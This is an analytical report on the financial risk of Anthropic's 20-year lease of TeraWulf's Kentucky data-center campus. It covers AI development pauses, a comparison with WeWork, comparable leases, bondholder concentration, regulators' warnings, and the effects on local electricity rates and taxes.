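Anthropic announced a deliberate slowdown on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei gives the dates as November to January and the main reasons as security and alignment (getting the model to behave as intended).

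The training delay hardly matters to the lease. The Kentucky halls won't open for another year, and six weeks of base-case rent on the whole campus would be only about $82 million. Anthropic's commitments for the year average about $8 billion every six weeks, whether or not it is training models, but it can use the machines for other work. In his interview with Patel, Amodei said capacity moves between research and customers according to demand. Anthropic had been paying extra for short-term computing in the third quarter, so it may have welcomed some spare machines.

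The release pause is riskier. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models, but Amodei wrote that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Patel had suggested to him that a company that stopped training would keep its margins for about two months, until it no longer had the best model. OpenAI's experience in the autumn suggests that this was only a slight exaggeration. A pause of a few weeks should be harmless, but one that lasted through 2027 while competitors kept releasing models could keep Anthropic from growing as much as it needs to. Before the listing, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might delay releases or limit sales of Anthropic's best models.

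A pause imposed by law would affect every company, at least in the United States, so Anthropic wouldn't lose customers to a domestic rival that kept improving its models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a temporary ban on improving the most capable models. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running finished models for customers.

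Under that rule the halls in Hawesville would stay busy, but each machine might earn much less. Serving customers accounted for only a minority of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. Figures from Sacra, a research firm, imply a total of about $8.9 billion, which would make serving customers 27% of the spending. Kahn puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion, which would make serving customers 20%. On either estimate, a ban would leave Anthropic with roughly four to five times as much capacity for customers as it had been using. If OpenAI and Google were in the same position, prices would fall sharply, and so would the rent a new tenant would offer for a data center.

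The length of a pause would matter more than its exact rules. Serving costs have been growing fast enough to fill that extra capacity in about two years. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that AI research should pause as soon as possible and that reducing the danger to a very low level requires many years of slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable but wants laws that limit the speed of development. In November, nonprofits asked a California court to stop five groups of developers from building or deploying more capable systems, EconoTimes reports. A pause of several years is much more plausible over a 20-year lease than over a five-year one, though it is not the most likely outcome.

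Anthropic would probably still owe the rent. Leases rarely excuse a tenant because a new law made its business less profitable, and a ban on training wouldn't make it illegal to run Claude in Kentucky. The lease might contain an unusual clause about such laws, but neither company has disclosed one.

### The defense of early commitments

Defenders of long leases argue that a slowdown in AI is less likely to hurt a tenant than a shortage of electricity. Sacra's figures support this argument for 2026. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. Its revenue per dollar of that spending fell from $2.08 to $1.72, mainly because of the expensive short-term capacity it needed after ordering too little.

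New capacity may also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from October 2025, estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait between ordering computing and receiving it. If the trend at the time continued, OpenAI would have about $1 trillion of computing around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035. AI progress might then slow because companies couldn't get enough data centers, and a finished campus would become more valuable. The analysts in Nová's article seem not to have considered this possibility.

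The defenders also argue, correctly, that companies will need data centers for inference even if they train less. But Anthropic spends more on computing for research than for inference, so customers' use would have to grow several times over to make up for losing all of the research. That may well happen by the time the Kentucky site is full in 2028. The defenders' argument depends on this rapid growth, which is in dispute.

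Scarcity today is also weak evidence of scarcity in 2040. The defense is convincing for perhaps the first five years of the lease, when new grid connections will still be slow and most competing sites will be unfinished. A tenant that signs for 20 years accepts a lot of risk in the later years in exchange for power it needs now.

### The WeWork comparison

WeWork is a precedent for a company with long-term bills and short customer contracts. It leased office floors for an average of about 15 years, divided them up and rented desks and rooms to members, some by the month. Its attempt to go public failed in September 2019.

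| | WeWork, mid-2019 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future commitments | $47 billion | $901 billion |
| Annualized revenue | $3.1 billion | $68 billion |
| Years of revenue needed to pay the commitments | 15 | 13 |
| Signed customer business, as a share of commitments | 8% | 1% |
| Cash and credit, as a share of commitments | 5% | 29% |
| Operating loss, as a share of revenue | 89% | 3% |

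(WeWork's commitments are rent, while Anthropic's also include cloud computing and chips. The figure for Anthropic's signed business is from June.)

Anthropic is hardly better than WeWork on the mismatch itself, and its customers have promised much less relative to what it owes than WeWork's had. It is far stronger on losses and funding, the last two rows. WeWork was losing almost a dollar for every dollar of sales, so it needed new investors even when its offices were full. Anthropic was close to breaking even and had just raised more money than most companies ever raise.

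Anthropic's product also differs from WeWork's. WeWork's members could rent similar desks nearby, and when office rents fell, WeWork had to compete with landlords who charged less than it was paying. Anthropic sells the use of its AI models, which its landlord can't offer. This protects Anthropic as long as its models are among the best. If they became ordinary, it would be reselling computing at the market price, which would put it in a position much closer to WeWork's.

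WeWork's failure also took longer than its critics expected. SoftBank, its largest investor, rescued it in 2019, and even after the pandemic emptied its offices in 2020, it didn't file for bankruptcy until November 2023. Anthropic has richer backers with more reasons to help it, so a similar decline could take even longer.

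## The same contracts across the industry

Several other former bitcoin miners have leased unfinished campuses to AI and cloud companies and borrowed against the rent. The largest technology companies use similar arrangements for much bigger projects. An investor who buys the Kentucky bonds may therefore already own other bonds that depend on the same few tenants.

### Comparable leases

Hut 8, one of those former miners, leased out a data center at its Beacon Point campus in Texas in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports rent of at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, or a total of $25.1 billion if the tenant takes three five-year extensions. The extensions would bring in 56% more than the first 15 years, which matches a steady rise of 3% a year. The base case's escalator therefore looks normal for the industry.

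The table compares Kentucky and Beacon Point with Cipher's Barber Lake campus in Texas and with Hyperion, a giant campus in Louisiana that Meta is building with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl.

| | Kentucky | Beacon Point | Barber Lake | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Anthropic | Unnamed, "high-investment-grade" | Fluidstack | Meta |
| Initial term | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 4 years, renewable up to 20 |
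| Contracted revenue | $19 billion | At least $9.8 billion | About $3.8 billion | Depends on renewals |
| Outside guarantor | Google, for a limited period | None announced | Google, up to about $1.7 billion | None; Meta guarantees the campus's value |
| Owner when the lease ends | TeraWulf | Hut 8 | Cipher | Blue Owl's funds (80%) and Meta (20%) |

In the first three deals, the landlord keeps the building and takes the risk that nobody else wants it. At Hyperion, Meta has taken on much of that risk through a residual value guarantee. Meta can leave after four years, but if it leaves within the first 16 years and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit.

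Suppose Anthropic had a similar arrangement in Kentucky, with a guaranteed value equal to TeraWulf's remaining debt, and left after year five. In the earlier illustration, that debt was $4.34 billion and the campus was worth $2.96 billion, so Anthropic would owe $1.38 billion. The bondholders would lose nothing if Anthropic could pay. Meta almost certainly could pay under its guarantee, but if Anthropic were bankrupt, the bondholders would have a claim alongside many other creditors.

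S&P rated Hyperion's bonds A+ based on a four-year lease, while TeraWulf is preparing to sell high-yield bonds backed by a 20-year lease. Lenders evidently care more about who is promising to pay than about how long the lease lasts.

A stronger tenant can also make up for a shorter lease. With first-year coverage of 1.2 and the base case's first-year rent, a 20-year lease supports about $5.0 billion of debt at 7.75%. At 6.125%, the interest rate on $2 billion of notes that Cipher sold for a campus leased to Amazon, a 15-year lease supports $4.8 billion. (In practice a strong tenant would probably bargain for lower rent, which would cancel some of the benefit.)

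The length of a lease matters more when the tenant is weak. CleanSpark, also a former miner, signed a 20-year lease in Sandersville, Georgia, worth about $6.6 billion. In September, CleanSpark (2026) priced $2.276 billion of senior secured notes. In the next table, we assume that all of those notes are for Sandersville.

| Campus | Length of lease | Contracted revenue | Project bonds | Bonds as a share of revenue | Years of average rent owed |
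|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barber Lake | 10 years | $3.8 billion | $1.7 billion | 45% | 4.5 |
| Lake Mariner | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $3.2 billion | 48% | 4.8 |
| Sandersville | 20 years | $6.6 billion | $2.3 billion | 34% | 6.9 |
| Kentucky | 20 years | $19 billion | $5 billion planned | 26% | 5.3 |
| Abernathy | 25 years | $9.5 billion | $1.3 billion | 14% | 3.4 |

Measured in years of rent, TeraWulf's planned borrowing in Kentucky is slightly larger than the borrowing at the two campuses with ten-year leases, but the longer lease makes up for this by giving TeraWulf more time to refinance. The borrowing looks modest as a share of contracted revenue mostly because the lease is long.

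### How much the large companies have promised

The hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, show the same pattern. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, uses the latest filings of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle to total the leases they had signed but not yet started, and gets about $1,304 billion. The Kentucky lease equals about 1.5% of that.

The Business Times' *Meta, Microsoft lead US$850 billion boom in data centre leases* (2026) put the total at $850 billion in June. By early August it was about $1,090 billion for the same five companies that Sean counts, according to a Reuters tally cited in StartupCafe's *Companiile mari de tehnologie își asumă obligaţii de peste 1.000 miliarde dolari* (2026). Alphabet's leases of this kind grew 53% in one quarter and Meta's grew 27.5%.

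Most of these companies can afford these sums, though they are large. If the leases averaged 15 years, $1,304 billion would be about $87 billion a year across the five companies, and Alphabet alone earned about $132 billion in 2025. The payments will also start gradually. Sean reports that Microsoft's leases begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2034, and Meta's between late 2026 and 2036.

中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026) reports that Oracle had $260 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly seven times the lease liabilities already on its balance sheet. The leases run 15 to 19 years. Spread over 17 years, they would cost about $15 billion a year, more than the $12.4 billion Oracle earned in fiscal 2025. Oracle has warned that the leases may not match its contracts with customers, so it could owe rent for years after a customer leaves.

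The most important customer here is OpenAI, which reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. That is about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's revenue run rate of about $50 billion in late November 2026. Oracle therefore has the same mismatch as Anthropic, except that a large part of Oracle's revenue would come from one customer.

Anthropic's own total is comparable to a hyperscaler's. It had $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started at the end of June, and 中财网 puts Microsoft's at $329.1 billion. Microsoft makes a profit of more than $100 billion a year, and Anthropic was still making operating losses in the third quarter. (Adding Anthropic's leases to the $1,304 billion might count some buildings twice, because a cloud company can lease a data center and then lease its contents to Anthropic.)

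These companies also borrow directly. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or around 8% of all bonds sold by investment-grade companies. The estimate excludes chipmakers and data center operators, so it wouldn't include the Kentucky bonds or CleanSpark's notes. Total borrowing for data centers in 2026 must be well above $305 billion.

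### A few tenants behind many bonds

Google backstops rent at campuses developed by TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, so a fund manager who buys bonds from all three is less diversified than the companies' different managers, sites and builders suggest.

In December 2025, Hut 8 leased its River Bend campus in Louisiana to Fluidstack for 15 years and about $7 billion. Anthropic is the intended user, and Google agreed to back the rent for the full 15 years. Google is also the guarantor at the Kentucky campus, Lake Mariner, Abernathy and Barber Lake. Fluidstack rents space at four of these five campuses, and Anthropic is to use all or part of at least three.

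Suppose a fund owns bonds on ten campuses, each with a 5% chance of default over the next few years. If the campuses have ten unrelated tenants, the chance that at least half of the bonds default is about 1 in 16,000. If they all have the same tenant, and a bond defaults only when that tenant fails, the chance is 1 in 20. The average number of defaults is the same in both cases, so a fund that looked only at the average would miss the higher risk of many defaults at once.

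Real portfolios fall between those extremes, and Google's support helps a lot while it lasts. Once that support ended in Kentucky, the bondholders there would be exposed to Anthropic's credit risk, like everyone else who had lent against Anthropic's rent payments.

Bondholders would also recover less if Anthropic left several campuses in the same month, because the landlords would compete for the same few replacement tenants. In the earlier illustration without Google's guarantee, the next tenant paid 60% of Anthropic's rent and bondholders lost $0.82 billion. If competition pushed the new rent down to 50% of Anthropic's, they would lose about $1.6 billion, or 37% of what TeraWulf owed them.

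There is a similar group around OpenAI. In late 2025, banks arranged about $38 billion of loans for two campuses in Texas and Wisconsin. The developer Vantage is building them for Oracle, which will use them for OpenAI. Oracle is the formal tenant, but its ability to pay depends partly on OpenAI.

The developers' share prices already move as though investors see them as one group. Moadel notes that IREN rose 10% on November 3 in a rally that also lifted Cipher and TeraWulf, the day before the Texas moratorium pledge sent all three down. This is weak evidence about defaults, since shares within most industries rise and fall together. But it suggests that if one developer had trouble selling bonds, the others might have trouble that same week.

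### Who ends up holding the debt

Developers usually sell this kind of bond only to large institutions, but much of the money belongs to ordinary savers. In the best-known example, Hyperion, the bond manager Pimco reportedly bought about $18 billion of the roughly $27 billion of bonds, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. Both manage money for pension funds, insurers and people with retirement accounts.

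The Kentucky bonds will attract a somewhat different group of investors because they are high-yield. The natural buyers are high-yield mutual funds, hedge funds and some insurers. Index funds may also buy them, since these funds generally buy whatever enters the index they track.

US rules require a life insurer to hold about three times as much capital against a BB bond as against a BBB bond, so insurers have a strong reason to prefer better-rated debt. If Anthropic earned an investment-grade rating and the agencies then upgraded the Kentucky bonds, insurers could buy many more of them. A later downgrade would raise the capital requirement again, and some insurers would sell just as prices were falling.

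Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, are the other important group. In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimated that these funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies and that the figure could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Pension funds and insurers also supply much of this money. A pension fund could easily be exposed to Anthropic's rent through a high-yield fund, a private credit fund and its shares in Google, and its trustees might not know the total exposure.

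These loans rarely trade, so their reported values change slowly. That makes private credit look less volatile than the bond market and makes it harder for outsiders to tell who has lost money.

### What regulators have said

The Bank of England gave the most detailed official warning in late 2026. In the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and argued that the growing links among lenders and companies make trouble in one area more likely to spread to others.

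The Bank of England put hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That sum includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. It is the amount these companies might have to pay, and they will normally pay most of it and get something useful in return, so quoting it as a possible loss would be badly misleading.

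The same report contains a good argument against alarm. The Bank found that spillovers across markets were limited and the UK financial system had been resilient, even though investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI earnings since July and bond yields in several advanced economies had reached their highest in nearly two decades. But those were swings in expectations. No large AI tenant had yet stopped paying rent, which would be a harder test.

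The Bank observes that AI investment increases the demand for capital, which may be pushing up interest rates around the world. This applies directly to Kentucky. Developers that borrowed in 2025 and 2026 will often need to refinance within a few years of each other, which may raise their own borrowing costs.

In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI stock valuations, combined with tighter credit, would cut global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. That would be unpleasant but far less severe than the 2008 crisis. 中财网 reports that rating agencies have already partly accounted for the hyperscalers' leases that have not yet started, so a wave of downgrades is unlikely when those leases reach the balance sheet.

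### What electricity customers in Kentucky would pay

Anthropic's lease depends on a power contract that still lacked final approval when Anthropic signed. TeraWulf had asked for a decision by July 27 and warned that delay could affect the project's financing, according to an order of the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026), which regulates the state's utilities. The commission approved the contract on August 21, more than six weeks after the lease.

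The sellers are Big Rivers, a nonprofit cooperative that supplies wholesale power, and Kenergy, the local cooperative that distributes it. Big Rivers' *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms, except for some redacted prices. Big Rivers will buy the campus's electricity on the market run by MISO, the regional grid operator, and pass on the full cost. It doesn't have to build a power plant or supply the campus from its own plants, so no plant would sit idle in Hancock County if Anthropic left.

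If the campus needs new transmission equipment, TeraWulf's subsidiary has to deposit the estimated cost in advance and pay any excess afterward.

TeraWulf's energy plan for the state lists what the utilities will earn. Big Rivers gets a surcharge of more than $15 million a year and more than $10 million for transmission, and Kenergy gets more than $1 million. Once Big Rivers' profits pass a set level, 60% of the excess pays down costs that customers still owe from earlier smelter losses, and 40% goes back to customers as bill credits.

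If the campus closed, customers would mainly lose that income, which is at least $26 million a year. They faced a similar loss after the smelter closed in 2022, which cost Big Rivers about $40 million of transmission revenue.

Customers have decent protection for the first six years, when TeraWulf's subsidiary must pay for 482 MW on a take-or-pay basis. If the campus were empty, the subsidiary would still owe roughly the $26 million, plus the cost of capacity (a payment to power plants for being available). At $217 per megawatt-day, the average price in MISO's 2025 auction, 482 MW of capacity would cost about $38 million a year. The total of about $64 million is only half of what the subsidiary would owe under the take-or-pay clauses common elsewhere, probably because it wouldn't have to buy electricity it didn't use.

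The protection is weaker if the subsidiary can't pay. The subsidiary must post collateral equal to twice its highest expected monthly bill, and prepay or secure each year's capacity. TeraWulf's tax estimates imply an electricity bill of about $233 million a year, so two months would be roughly $40 million. That should cover unpaid bills, especially since Big Rivers can start billing daily if the debt exceeds the collateral. But if the campus failed after its first year, the collateral wouldn't replace about $130 million in surcharges and transmission fees for five more years. The contract also generally rules out claims for lost profits.

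The power contract could become a problem for the landlord too. It lasts 15 years from about the time the campus starts up, then renews for five years at a time unless one side gives two years' notice. The utilities could end it around 2043, when Anthropic's lease would have four or five years left. Kentucky law requires them to serve customers in their territory, so the campus would probably still get power, but the surcharges could go up.

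TeraWulf also agreed that its campus can lose power before households do in the most serious grid emergencies. WEKU (2026) describes this as an alternative to rolling blackouts. Bondholders will want to know whether such an interruption entitles Anthropic to reduced rent.

The commission found that the contract had "adequate protections" for customers (Niemeyer, 2026, *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*). An attorney for an environmental group objected that customers could still end up paying for regional transmission lines built to serve the data center. The objection is reasonable because a contract in Hawesville can't control how MISO divides its costs among several states.

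Forward Kentucky's *Kentuckians paid millions in electricity costs for a steel mill* describes an earlier Big Rivers discount contract under which other customers covered millions of dollars in fuel costs for the mill. The TeraWulf contract passes market costs to the data center, which should keep other customers from having to cover them.

Customers near TeraWulf's other Kentucky site, Muskie, could be more exposed. The state attorney general's office says the proposed campus could help offset the cost of a cooling tower at a West Virginia power plant (Tate, 2026, *Data center could help lower cost of Kentucky Power cooling tower project*). If the utility counted on that money and the campus closed early or never opened, the utility's remaining customers would have to make up the difference. The same would be true of any power plant built mainly for Muskie.

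### Taxes and jobs in Hancock County

TeraWulf expects the Hawesville campus to generate more than $22 million in local taxes in its first full year. That is about $2,400 for each of the county's roughly 9,000 residents. More than $15 million would come from property taxes and about $7 million from a school tax on electricity. The state would collect about $14 million more in sales tax on the electricity.

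TeraWulf also forecasts more than $1 billion in state and local taxes over the 20-year lease. The taxes it itemizes come to about $36 million a year, or $720 million over 20 years if they don't grow. The rest would have to come from rising prices, or from state property and income taxes that TeraWulf calls difficult to estimate. The commission noted that the local tax revenue was "not guaranteed".

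Tax breaks could be worth more than any of these taxes. Since 2025 Kentucky has offered qualifying data centers throughout the state an exemption from its 6% sales tax on equipment. TeraWulf expects Anthropic to spend about $10 billion on computers for Hawesville, so an exemption would save Anthropic about $600 million on the first set alone. In its energy plan, TeraWulf promises to pay all "applicable" taxes and estimates the sales tax on electricity, but it gives no figure for the computers, so it is unclear whether the project will get the exemption.

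The county will get fewer jobs than it lost with the smelter, which employed about 600 people. TeraWulf plans about 95 permanent jobs, plus whatever Anthropic adds. Gary Elder, who worked at the smelter for 40 years, told Niemeyer that the data center "might not be a bad thing" because of the tax revenue, though he worried about noise, pollution and electricity bills.

If Anthropic left, the county would lose the school tax on electricity almost immediately and any tax on the computers once their owners removed them. It could still tax the buildings, but an empty data center has a much lower assessed value than a full one. A school district that had hired teachers with the money would need another way to pay them.
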